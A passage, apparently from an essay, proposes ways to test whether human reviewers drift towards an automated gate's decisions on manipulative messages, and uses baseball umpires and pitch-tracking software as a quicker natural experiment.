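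If staff who work with the gate move towards its answers and the outsiders don't, the test is replacing the norm. If staff who rely on reviews become more lenient than the outsiders, tolerance is weakening the norm. If the outsiders change their minds too, the public's idea of manipulation has changed, and the better method is the one whose decisions change with it. With about 290 messages per team, the company would have a good chance of detecting a fall in agreement with the outsiders from 80% to 70%. It would also need to count the violations that reached customers.

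Baseball can provide an answer sooner. Umpires still call the pitches that nobody challenges, and the league publishes data on every pitch, so researchers can check whether the umpires' own strike zone moves towards the software's. The economist Brian Mills found in 2017 that umpires' calls had become more accurate after the league began grading them with cameras, so they seem to respond to measurement. Steep curveballs and batters with an unusually low crouch would make the best test, because the software's strike zone differs from the rulebook's in those cases.
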